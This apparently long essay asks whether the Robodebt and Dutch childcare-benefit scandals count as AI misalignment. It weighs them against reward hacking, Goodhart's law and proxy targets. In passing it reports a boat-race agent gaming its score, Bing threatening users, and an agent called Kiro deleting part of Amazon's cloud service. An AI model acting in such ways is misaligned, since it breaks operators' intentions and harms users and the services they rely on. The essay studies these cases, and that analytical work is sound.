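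The model therefore probably had more effect on who was harmed than on how many people were. In Robodebt, by contrast, automation removed the limit that staff numbers had placed on the number of false debts. Without the Dutch model, fewer people might have come under scrutiny for lacking Dutch nationality. Poor families would still have been at risk, because selecting people with large benefits also tends to select people with low incomes.

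### The same model under a proportionate law

If Toeslagen had used the same model but asked parents to repay only the excess they had received, the couple in the earlier example would have owed €144, however high their score. That debt would also have been below the €3,000 threshold for the "intent or gross negligence" mark.

The model was supposed to prevent large repayments, but the ministry admitted in its letter to parliament that checks often caused them, because under the strict law a small mistake could have large consequences for a parent's right to benefit. Under a proportionate law, catching a mistake early would usually have kept the debt small, as Toeslagen intended.

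Under a milder law, people without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks than others in the same position, and some would have waited months for money they needed. Officials would still have lost documents. A milder law might also have changed the model over time, since the model learned from officials' decisions, but nobody can now reconstruct how. The discrimination was wrong in itself, even where it cost nobody money, but the huge debts came from the law and the way officials applied it. These comparisons do not settle whether the model or the scheme around it was misaligned.

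### The two parliamentary inquiries and compensation

The first parliamentary inquiry reached a similar view of where the blame lay. Its report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, the politicians who had made and defended the strict law, and the administrative courts that had upheld it. Drawing on the inquiry's findings, Amnesty says the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Amnesty argues that this gave the authority a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

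A second inquiry, into government fraud policy more broadly, criticised the model more directly in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). It found that the technical system was inadequate, that nobody had corrected for bias and that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators. The last finding conflicts with the ministry's statement to parliament that it had tested the indicators and used only those with predictive value. The inquiry also found that officials had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. This mattered because a high score was at most a reason to recheck an application, while families could remain under suspicion of fraud for years.

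After the first inquiry, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. The process was slow, and Amnesty complained that a fixed payment did nothing to address the discrimination. In December 2024 the government still had not decided whether to compensate people for having been selected by the model. By 2026, according to the Rijksoverheid notice, all recognized parents had completed the full assessment of their claims. Hart van Nederland reports that parents who received compensation in error will not have to return it.

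## Who cites the scandals, and what they use them to show

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small advances in AI, without any sudden takeover. Its main text mentions neither Robodebt nor the Dutch scandal, although a welfare agency that lets software raise debts and ignores the people who object would illustrate the argument well.

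One absence is weak evidence for a claim about a whole literature. A proper test would search a representative set of works, from the books of Bostrom, Ord and Russell to the latest technical reports, and separate passing mentions from those that support an argument. Without such a count, the claim that writers on catastrophic risk seldom cite the scandals is only an impression, and a few of them do cite the scandals.

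### Discrimination, secrecy and state power

The scandals are much easier to find in work on the harms of present-day systems, often as a line or two in a list. The Dutch case is usually cited as an example of discrimination. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems and how organizations respond, lists it in a table with Google's antisemitic search suggestions and a tool that set Medicaid budgets in Idaho. The entry describes a discriminatory algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. In its title for the case, the AI Incident Database also attributes the false accusations to a "discriminatory algorithm."

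Other writers use the cases to show what happens when people can't find out how a system has judged them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the Dutch case as an example of failed auditability, along with COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It criticizes the Dutch system for using an algorithm to score citizens without their knowledge and without letting them see their scores. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) pairs Robodebt with an American case in which tenant-screening software led a landlord to refuse a severely disabled man permission to move in with his mother. The software gave no reason for the result, which was based on a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. The comparison is fair, because Robodebt's debt notices also left people to guess how the department had reached its figures.

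*Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper about people's rights to evidence on automated decisions, lists both scandals among 30 disputes over government benefits and codes each as a case with full access and a successful outcome. This describes how each scandal ended better than it describes what happened earlier. The Robodebt entry refers to the Royal Commission and is dated 2023, more than three years after the government stopped averaging incomes. Before that, a senior official had misled the Ombudsman's office, and many people had repaid money they did not owe.

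Politicians have mostly cited the Dutch case in arguments about regulation. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports the different lessons several of them drew while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's top digital official, thought the Act would give people reason to trust AI in the public sector. Renske Leijten, a Socialist member of the Dutch parliament who had helped uncover the scandal, objected that the proposal put its duties mainly on companies that supplied risky systems, when the culprit in this case was a government using one. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wanted to ban all fraud prediction based on profiling.

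Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Politico that a human should always review government decisions based on AI. But in the Dutch scandal officials already checked every application the model selected, and parents still lost benefits over a missing document because the officials were applying an all-or-nothing law. Leijten's point fits the facts better, since it concerns how the tax authority used the model's scores and applied the law.

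### Mistakes in the retelling

Many of these short accounts overstate what the Dutch model did. The model only ranked applications for checking, but *Can AI be Auditable?* says the algorithm itself falsely accused over 20,000 families of fraud. Of the people whose applications the model selected, about 5,500 had been recognized as victims by early 2024. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so dual nationality was not one of its indicators, although *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* and Politico both give it as a risk factor.

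Politico's opening example has a similar problem. In 2012, the tax authority ordered Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, to repay more than €100,000. The article tells her story and then turns to the dangers of algorithms. But the tax authority did not start using the model until April 2013, so the model cannot have caused that first demand. Politico does say that the reason for her ordeal is unclear, but a reader would probably still think an algorithm was responsible.

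These mistakes do limited damage to the AI ethics critics' case. The data protection authority did find that the model discriminated, people couldn't see their scores, and the state ruined families who had little power to resist. The mistakes matter more to anyone who uses the scandal as evidence about machines. If the retellings move the blame from a law to a model, the scandal will look like a much better example of a machine going wrong than it was.

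### Writers who do speak of misalignment

The clearest exception is *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, some of whom work on catastrophic risk or close to it. One is at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and another is at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. In their account, a person or organization must be able to set and revise its goals to be in control. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit its own.

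Chin and colleagues use the Dutch case to illustrate a failure of the last condition. The tax authority had one goal, and the model, as part of the authority's larger system, in effect had another. They suggest that the model "presumably optimised for flagging applicants" with certain features related to nationality and income, and that this led the whole system to make bad decisions. They discuss the case alongside that of a chatbot that promised an Air Canada passenger a discount the airline's policy did not allow.

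Chin and colleagues hedge heavily. They write that the systems "arguably" had misaligned goals, put the model's "goal" in quotation marks, and allow that AI systems may not have goals at all. Whether their guess about the model is right depends on how it was trained and used. They can include the case because they define control by whether people can still get what they want, and on that definition a fairly simple program can take some control away from people without gaining any for itself. Most writing on loss of control instead imagines an AI that escapes human oversight, and a writer who used that definition would have less reason to mention a welfare model.

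An opinion article on the Australian news site Crikey applied the word to Robodebt a few days before the Royal Commission reported in July 2023. It says engineers have become much better at making AI powerful than at making it safe and aligned with human values, and presents Robodebt as an example of the result. It describes the scheme's goal as "optimising for the detection of non-compliance", much as OpenAI described the boat race.

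However, the article is a weak basis for the comparison. It says the tax office ran a trained program, but the Department of Human Services ran software that followed fixed rules. It also uses "misalignment" to mean both a machine failing to serve human goals and the state's administration failing to live up to democratic values, without separating the two. The second could happen with no machine involved. By the end, the article describes Robodebt as a decision to use a powerful deterrent against vulnerable people. If the government wanted deterrence, the software was doing roughly what the government intended.

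Two other works connect the scandals to advanced AI less directly. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), on how algorithms may hollow out political authority, cites both research on the Dutch scandal and the AI company Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of more capable models. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), on how to evaluate the most advanced AI, cites the Royal Commission's final report. These citations show that some writers on advanced AI know about the scandals, but not that they see them as misalignment.

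### Testing the vocabulary of AI safety on real accidents

Raji and Dobbe (2024) tried more deliberately to join the two literatures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They started from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that sorted possible AI accidents into types and became a standard reference for technical safety research. The 2016 paper defined an accident as a case where designers had an objective in mind and the system they built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Raji and Dobbe took three of its types and looked for a real case of each.

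Their example of unsafe exploration, in which a system does harm while it is still learning, was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car failed to recognize her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and the person who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that Uber's managers had a way to review their drivers' behavior but rarely used it, so a technical fix for missing supervision would have supplied something Uber already had. The investigators gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

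Their example of harmful side effects was a privacy lawsuit over data that Netflix released to improve its recommendations. They argued that the term "side effect" assumes a well-meaning designer, when a powerful organization may know that its system hurts other people and run it anyway. Their third type was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when good feedback is scarce or expensive. They illustrated it with a Houston hospital that spent $62 million on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. The developers relied on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept them from using patient records, and no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient.

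Each of these points would also apply to the welfare scandals. The Dutch officials who reviewed applications by hand, like Uber's managers, were a safeguard that failed to protect people. Robodebt continued despite tribunal decisions against it, so it is hard to call the harm an unforeseen side effect. Income averaging replaced fortnightly pay, which was expensive to find out, with a yearly figure the government already had.

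Yet Raji and Dobbe use neither scandal, probably because of timing. Their paper cites nothing published after 2020, which suggests they wrote it before the Dutch government fell and well before the Royal Commission. The omission is therefore weak evidence that they thought the cases irrelevant. Dobbe later worked on the Dutch scandal directly, as one of Enbergs' co-authors, and wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) in response to a major international report on AI risk. The 2016 paper and the Dutch scandal both appear in the references of *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which approaches AI through the engineering discipline that studies accidents in aircraft and industrial plants. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites Raji and Dobbe's paper.

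### Do the two groups work apart?

The separation between the two groups might explain the silence, if a few people like Dobbe account for most of the contact between them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure that separation. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. They then classed authors by the keywords in their papers and examined who had written with whom. In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, both authors were in the same group.

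Roytburg and Miller's other results are less dramatic. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had work that matched keywords from both fields, which would not happen if the fields were closed to each other. Safety and ethics researchers were less connected than they would be if the labels were random, but they were not cut off from each other. A chain of at most five collaborations linked 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the two labels at random among the same authors.

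They also stress how much the connection depends on a small elite. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration thus seems to arise because a few researchers write with very many others, which would be true in any field.

Using these figures to explain why someone did not cite Robodebt has a larger problem. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured who writes together, not who reads or cites whom. They left out journals and preprints, where much of the catastrophic-risk argument appears, and their "safety" group includes people who make models more reliable and may have no view on catastrophe. A writer could also have heard of the Dutch scandal, which brought down a government, without having a co-author in AI ethics. The separation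 between the two groups could more plausibly explain why a writer who had heard of it never looked into the details, especially as many of the documents on the Dutch model are in Dutch.

### Evidence, politics and rival priorities

Roytburg and Miller also say that the two fields accept almost entirely different kinds of evidence. Safety researchers tend to attack a system on purpose to see how it fails, while ethics researchers audit systems in use to find out whom they treat unfairly. The boat race suits the first approach because a researcher can change the reward, run the training again and see whether the boat still circles the lagoon. Nobody can rerun Robodebt under a government that had promised smaller savings. Researchers have to rely on testimony, internal documents and the findings of inquiries, which lawyers know how to weigh but most machine-learning researchers don't.

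This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because some work on catastrophic risk does draw on messy real events. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cites two entries from the AI Incident Database about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, one in which it reportedly threatened users and another in which it could not find film times because it had the date wrong. A literature that cites such incidents cannot be excluding the scandals only because the evidence is too informal. Chatbots are at least the kind of technology these writers worry about, which probably matters more than how tidy the evidence is.

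Party politics could also play a part. Robodebt is hard to mention in Australia without taking a side: the Crikey article blames "the previous government" and praises its successor for setting up the Royal Commission. Someone trying to persuade both main parties to regulate AI might prefer a politically neutral example, such as the boat. But this would matter much less to a writer in Britain or the United States, and party politics is a poor explanation in the Dutch case, since the first parliamentary inquiry there blamed politicians, officials and judges. There is no direct evidence that anyone avoided either case for this reason.

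The rivalry between the two groups is a more likely influence. Roytburg and Miller say AI ethics critics object to "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until distant dangers have been dealt with, while the other group objects that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. A catastrophic-risk writer who emphasized Robodebt might seem to concede that the urgent problem is how governments treat the poor, and an AI ethics critic who called it misaligned might seem to accept that it was a technical problem with a technical solution. Roytburg and Miller suggest that these disagreements explain the separation they measured, but they did not test this, and it would be hard to show that a particular writer left out a particular case for this reason.

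### What would justify leaving the scandals out

Most of these explanations for writers' behaviour have no bearing on whether the scandals are good evidence. A reader who knew both literatures thoroughly and had no colleagues, funders or party to please would have no reason to ignore Robodebt because of separate professional circles or rivalry, but might have reason to if they doubted the evidence. A writer can also be right to leave the scandals out, even if they do so only because nobody around them brings them up.

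The strongest reason for catastrophic-risk writers to leave out the scandals would be that the scandals are not examples of what they fear. Robodebt's software only divided and subtracted. It did not learn, so it could not have found an unexpected way to raise more debts, as the boat in OpenAI's CoastRunners experiment found a lagoon where it could score points without finishing the race. The Dutch model did learn, but it only ranked files. If neither scheme was optimising some measure, or if each did what the government wanted, calling them misaligned would mislead people about both the scandals and AI.

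A more modest justification for preferring the boat race is that the harm in the scandals had too many causes. The strict Dutch law would have ruined families even without the model. A writer who wants to show what a badly chosen objective can do by itself needs a case in which other things stayed the same. That is a good reason to choose the boat race for this purpose, though the same requirement would rule out almost every disaster outside a laboratory.

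Writers may also have better examples now. Chin and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. A program that takes drastic action nobody asked for fits the catastrophic-risk argument better than a benefits system does. But this cannot explain why someone writing in 2021, with far fewer such incidents to choose from, would pass over the Dutch scandal, which had just forced a government to resign.

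All three justifications apply to claims about what machines will do. The catastrophic-risk argument also makes claims about institutions, and the simplicity of Robodebt's software hardly matters to those.

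## Was anything being optimized?

A writer on catastrophic risk could defend leaving Robodebt out by arguing that misaligned systems are dangerous because they search for ways to score well, and a search can turn up something the designers never considered. Robodebt's software did not search; it averaged incomes the same way throughout the scheme. On this argument, Robodebt shows that a government can adopt a bad rule and apply it to hundreds of thousands of people, but not what happens when an optimizer has the wrong goal.

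The argument has force, because the CoastRunners boat is interesting for the search that led to its behavior. A more capable program might have found the lagoon sooner and scored higher without racing any better. But running Robodebt on a computer a thousand times as powerful would only have produced the same false debts faster.

Misalignment in the broad sense does not require a search. A thermostat with crossed wires is misaligned in this sense because it does not do what its makers intended. But this sense is little help to someone worried about catastrophe. Predictions that advanced systems will gather power or resist shutdown are about what a capable search would find, so the argument's first premise holds for these predictions.

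However, the search need not involve machine learning. Goodhart's law, in its popular wording, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the law mathematically and suggests that its harmful form may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment it works in, "even without machine learning". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) represents optimization as keeping the cases where a measure exceeds some threshold and then raising the threshold. The mathematics is the same whether a program or an office of people selects the cases.

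Robodebt did apply a fixed formula, but that describes only the program. An optimizer could also be the training process that produced a program, or the organization that chose the program and wanted something from it.

### The program and the training process

Robodebt's program had no options to compare, because it could produce only one answer from a person's records. The Dutch risk classification model did select applications, by scoring them so that officials could check the highest scorers. This was a limited kind of optimization, because the model could only rank applications that parents had already sent in, whereas the boat could go and find more points. The model had some influence on its later versions, because staff retrained it partly on applications it had selected, but it did not select them in order to have that influence.

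Robodebt had no training process either, because people wrote its rules, but the Dutch model did. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes a standard definition on which a program learns if its performance at a task, as judged by some measure, improves with experience. The Dutch model's experience was the officials' earlier checks, and its measure was how well it separated correct applications from incorrect ones. So the Dutch case did involve an optimizer, and one can ask whether it had the wrong target.

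### Two meanings of "proxy"

That question is harder to answer because "proxy" has two meanings. When OpenAI called the boat's score a proxy, it meant a target proxy, which a model is trained to increase. The glossary in Amnesty International's report on the Dutch model uses the word for a feature proxy, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. A model uses a feature proxy only to help predict something else.

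The two problems need different fixes. If a model treats people unfairly because it uses their postcodes, removing the postcodes may help, although other inputs may carry much the same information. If the target is bad, the designers have to measure something else, because a model trained on fewer inputs is still optimized for the same target.

They also respond differently to a more capable optimizer. With a bad target, better optimization can make the outcome worse, as it did in the boat race. With a feature proxy, a model with more data might find better predictors and rely less on the proxy, or it might get better at inferring people's ethnicity, and there is no general reason to expect one over the other.

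Published work sometimes confuses the two. *Toward equitable digital health* discusses variables that stand in for race or social class, and its example is an American algorithm that used the cost of people's health care as a stand-in for their health needs. But that algorithm predicted cost, so cost was a target proxy. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* classifies the same kind of algorithm more accurately under "label bias", which means training a model on a biased substitute for the ideal target.

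In the Dutch model, the combination of age and citizen service number was a feature proxy for having immigrated. The nationality field recorded nationality directly, so it was not a proxy. Robodebt had no such feature proxy. It calculated a debt from income and benefit figures and used that as a proxy for what the person really owed. The best-known complaint about the Dutch model concerns its inputs, while the complaint about the boat concerns its target. Saying that the boat, the Dutch model and Robodebt all relied on bad proxies could therefore mislead readers into thinking they failed in the same way.

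### Did the Dutch model optimize for nationality?

Chin and colleagues confuse a model's target with its inputs when they suggest that the Dutch model "presumably" optimized for flagging applicants with features related to nationality and income patterns. Amnesty, relying on the investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that a new application scored higher the more it resembled past incorrect ones. The model was therefore trained to flag applications that were probably incorrect, and it used nationality and income to predict this.

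The model's history supports this reading. The weight on nationality fell over time, and staff kept using the childcare model for the same purpose for a year after removing the indicator. Neither would make sense if the target had been to flag people without Dutch nationality.

Chin and colleagues could reply that they meant the rule the model learned, whatever its training target. They mention goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training examples but differs from the intended one. A model might in principle have learned to flag foreigners as a shortcut to flagging mistakes. But lacking Dutch nationality was not enough on its own for a high score. Nationality was one influence among many, and although that influence was discriminatory, it does not make flagging foreigners the model's goal.

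Chin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, which wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend, as an example of AI making an organization's decisions worse, not of a misaligned goal. The Dutch model, also a risk score that treated groups unequally, fits better in that same category.

The Dutch model may still have had a bad target, for a reason Chin and colleagues do not give. It learned from officials' decisions, some of which went against parents only because a document was missing. To that extent, it learned to predict who would have trouble with paperwork.

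Thomas and Uminsky describe a similar problem in medicine, from work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer. A model meant to predict strokes gave weight to accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. Its data recorded who had been diagnosed with a stroke, not who had had one, so it had largely learned to find people who use a lot of health care. It is unknown how far the Dutch data differed from the truth, because the government's study of the files did not judge whether officials had decided correctly.

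### Two models with clearer target proxies

The American health algorithm is a much better example of a learned system with the wrong target. Hospitals used it to find patients who would benefit from extra care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spends less on Black patients, partly because they have worse access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

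SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, reports that this make of software covered 70 million patients a year in the United States. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that 17.7 per cent of the patients the software put on the fast track for help were Black, and that the share would have been 46.5 per cent without the bias.

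According to the slides, the algorithm predicted costs accurately. As in the boat race, this rules out incompetence, because predicting costs better would not have corrected the error. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. It adds that they warned their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

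Even so, the health algorithm only reproduced a gap between cost and need that was already in the hospital data, whereas the boat's program found a way of scoring that its designers had not known about. The health algorithm is good evidence that designers choose convenient targets and that accurate prediction does not make up for a bad choice, but weaker evidence that a system will exploit a badly chosen target in surprising ways.

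Rotterdam's welfare fraud model used both kinds of proxy and also performed poorly. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 people on benefits, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code from the city, which also accidentally released the training data in a web page's code. The model used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree was a short series of questions about a person, and each corrected for the mistakes of the trees before it.

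The model was trained to predict a label of "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but the "yes" label also covered people who had broken a rule unintentionally. The people in the training data were not typical, because many had been investigated after anonymous tips or through campaigns aimed at particular groups. About half the people in the data had the "yes" label, whereas random checks found some breach in only about 21 per cent of cases. The data included 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the model's most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores.

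The feature proxies were the 20 or so inputs about language, which Lighthouse Reports treats as stand-ins for ethnicity. Its reporters made two copies of the data, giving everyone poor Dutch in the first and good Dutch in the second. The model flagged people in the first copy 2.22 times as often as in the second. The city changed its choice of inputs four times, could not remove the bias and suspended the model in 2021.

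Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, the model would have raised that share from 21 to about 32 per cent, and two thirds of the people it selected would have broken no rule. One outside expert who saw its performance curve called it "essentially random guessing". Like the chess program that loses, the model was poor at its own task. It gives AI ethics critics a strong example, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a system is very good at pursuing the wrong thing.

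### The organization as an optimizer

None of this helps with Robodebt, which had no learned model. If the scheme had an optimizer, it was the department or the government behind it.

Organizations can search for ways to raise a number. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky report that some hospitals responded by cancelling scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, leaving patients queuing in ambulances, or moving stretchers into hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. At the American bank Wells Fargo, pressure to sell more products to each customer led employees to open 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. People under pressure to raise a number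 found these methods, much as the boat's program found the lagoon.

Some of what is known about Robodebt fits this pattern. The government had promised large savings, and the department dropped its requests to employers, left its telephone number off the letter and added an automatic fee. Each of these changes made a review cheaper or a demand larger. Chin and colleagues use the term "goal shift" for a gradual change in what an organization pursues. Their example is researchers who begin by trying to do good work and end up maximizing their number of publications. The department would be another example if it set out to recover money people owed and came to value raising debts for its own sake.

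But an organization that was in a hurry and short of staff could have taken the same steps. Leaving out the telephone number, for instance, was a way to save staff time whether or not it produced more debts. The most important change, averaging without first looking for the real figures, happened once, in July 2015. The case for optimization would be much stronger if officials had compared several procedures by how much debt each one raised and kept the one that raised the most. The documented evidence consists of a savings figure and a procedure that was expected to reach it. So the department probably selected for savings, but there is little sign of the repeated search that people carried out at Wells Fargo.

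In the Dutch case, Amnesty says the tax authority's fraud detection had to pay for itself. Amnesty also cites a 2020 article in the newspaper Trouw, which reported that the authority decided in advance how much its work against fraud should bring in. Such requirements put real pressure on officials to raise a set amount. But once officials have covered costs, the requirement to do so gives them no reason to take more. Amnesty's inference that they would seize as much as possible therefore needs a further motive, such as wanting a safe margin or a larger budget.

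The argument for leaving Robodebt out therefore works for the software but is weaker for the department. Catastrophic-risk writers who want to use the scheme have to say that the optimizer was a group of people who chose the software. It also matters whether savings were the government's goal or a proxy for it, because if they were the goal, the department was pursuing what the government wanted.

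### Selecting on a noisy measure

Selection can cause trouble even without an inventive search. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, a measure M is the sum of the true goal G and an error:

M = G + error

For Robodebt, M is the debt the department calculates, G is what the person really owes, and the error comes from averaging. Suppose true debts and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. A negative debt means the government owes the person money. Let the standard deviation be A$1,000 for true debts and A$2,000 for errors.

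The variances are the squares of these figures, 1 million and 4 million, so true debts account for one fifth of the variance in apparent debts. For normal variables, the expected true debt is the same fraction of the apparent one:

expected G = M × 1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 4,000,000) = M / 5

On average, someone with an apparent debt of A$5,000 therefore owes A$1,000, and the other A$4,000 is error. There is about a 13 per cent chance that the person owes nothing or is owed money. The errors average zero across everyone, but people with large apparent debts tend to have large positive errors.

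In this example, a larger apparent debt still suggests a larger true one. When the apparent debt is A$10,000, the expected true debt is A$2,000. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation benign because pushing the measure up still raises the goal, even as the two become less correlated. An agency could sensibly use such a measure to decide whose records to check first, but sending a bill for the full A$5,000 would be a mistake.

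El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that matters can be much worse if the error has heavy tails, with extreme errors far more common than under a normal distribution. The cases with the highest M may then have lower values of G than cases further down. They estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. This result probably matters less for Robodebt, because people could not owe back more benefit than they had received, which limited the errors.

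The normal example fits Robodebt in one important respect, since the department billed people for M as though it were G, but otherwise it fits poorly. It suggests that the trouble comes from choosing only the most extreme cases, but Robodebt was far less selective than the system it replaced, in which officers investigated only the most suspicious mismatches.

The errors also did not average zero among the people the scheme contacted, because data-matching tended to pick out honest people whom income averaging would harm. But even unbiased errors would have produced false debts, because the scheme pursued only overpayments. If nobody owed anything and the errors were as in the example, half of all people would have an apparent debt, averaging about A$1,600.

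Independence is the least realistic assumption. Someone who worked steadily all year and hid the income would have a large true debt and almost no averaging error. An honest casual worker who claimed for half the year could have a large error and no debt. Errors would then tend to be large where true debts were small. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula allows for this. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them, the expected goal is M multiplied by:

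(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With no covariance, this gives one fifth, as before. With a correlation of −0.5 between true debts and errors, *c* is −1 million and the numerator is zero. An apparent debt of A$5,000 would then be no guide to how much the person owed. With a stronger negative correlation, larger apparent debts would tend to go with smaller true ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive, but the example here does not meet that assumption. The real correlation for Robodebt is unknown.

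### When the goal leaves something out

A measure can also fail by omitting things people care about, even if it measures the rest perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot that acts for a human who values several things. The robot's goal includes only some of them, and resources are limited, so at some point getting more of one thing means having less of another.

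They prove that if the robot's efforts settle at a final state, everything its goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from an omitted good and use it to increase something the goal includes. This need not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable. Their main theorem is that the human's loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted goods can fall far enough and no amount of the other goods, within the resource limits, can make up for an endless fall in one of them.

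They illustrate this with a website whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20. A system told to maximize only revenue and engagement can raise each of them to about 7.1 by reducing the other two to zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total value falls from 20 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also plot a run from a different starting point, in which the total value rises before it falls, so early results could persuade the designers that the system was working.

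Robodebt involved a trade of this kind. The department gave up the accuracy of payroll records to process more cases, and a savings target alone gave it no reason to count the loss. But the theorem is about an agent that keeps making such trades until none are left, and the department is known to have made one very large trade. A fixed savings target is also a sum that an agency can reach, unlike the robot's goal.

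## Whose goal did the systems miss?

AI ethics critics can make a strong argument against calling either scandal a case of misalignment. If the Australian government wanted only savings, the department that pursued them was doing as it was told, and Robodebt failed only the people it billed. The Dutch tax authority, likewise, was strict on purpose.

### Policy, not the machine

The argument has four steps:

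1. Both systems did what the people in charge wanted.
2. A system is misaligned only when it fails to do what the people in charge want.
3. So neither system was misaligned, and the harm came from policy and from the power officials held over poor families.
4. Calling the harm misalignment therefore shifts blame from those people to a machine.

Australian commentators have defended much of this. The sociologist Paul Henman titled an article *Why robodebt was not a techno-failure*. According to an analysis on the news site InnovationAus, a fundamental failure of the scheme was institutional, because the public service did not live up to its formal responsibilities or to the public's trust. In *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, Bushell-Embling (2023) quotes Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, who described Robodebt as "just ordinary human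 decision-making applied at scale". He said that automation magnified the effect of those decisions but that they remained human. Graycar and Masters (2021) go further in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, saying that officials meant the process, "either directly or collaterally", to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients.

The political goals came before the software. In July 2014, according to the Royal Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the social services minister proposed a government-wide strategy for recovering debts from the public. His successor, Scott Morrison, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission contrasted governments that willingly support people with those that treat them as a drag on the economy, and gave Robodebt as an example of the second attitude.

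The worry about blame has some basis, because short accounts of the Dutch scandal often shift responsibility from a harsh law to a model. But calling a system misaligned doesn't excuse anyone, since people also chose the score in the boat race. In Australia, two inquiries have examined the conduct of named officials in detail. The worry is a good reason to say who chose a system's objective, but it doesn't determine whether the system was misaligned.

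### Aligned with what?

The critics' definition of misalignment is close to one that alignment researchers use. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He and others have since called this intent alignment. An assistant that misunderstands a request but is trying to help can still be aligned in this sense. Robodebt's software was not trying to do anything, so the definition fits it only loosely, but one can still ask whether it did what its operator intended.

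There are at least three other standards: what the operator tells parliament and the public the system is for, the law, and the interests of the people affected. Those interests need a narrow definition here, because someone who really was overpaid also has an interest in keeping the money. The relevant interests are not having to pay money one doesn't owe and being able to understand and challenge a demand.

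The table takes the operator to be the agency that ran each scheme.

| Standard | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's intention | Met in method, doubtful in result | Largely met |
| Operator's stated purpose | Failed | Mixed |
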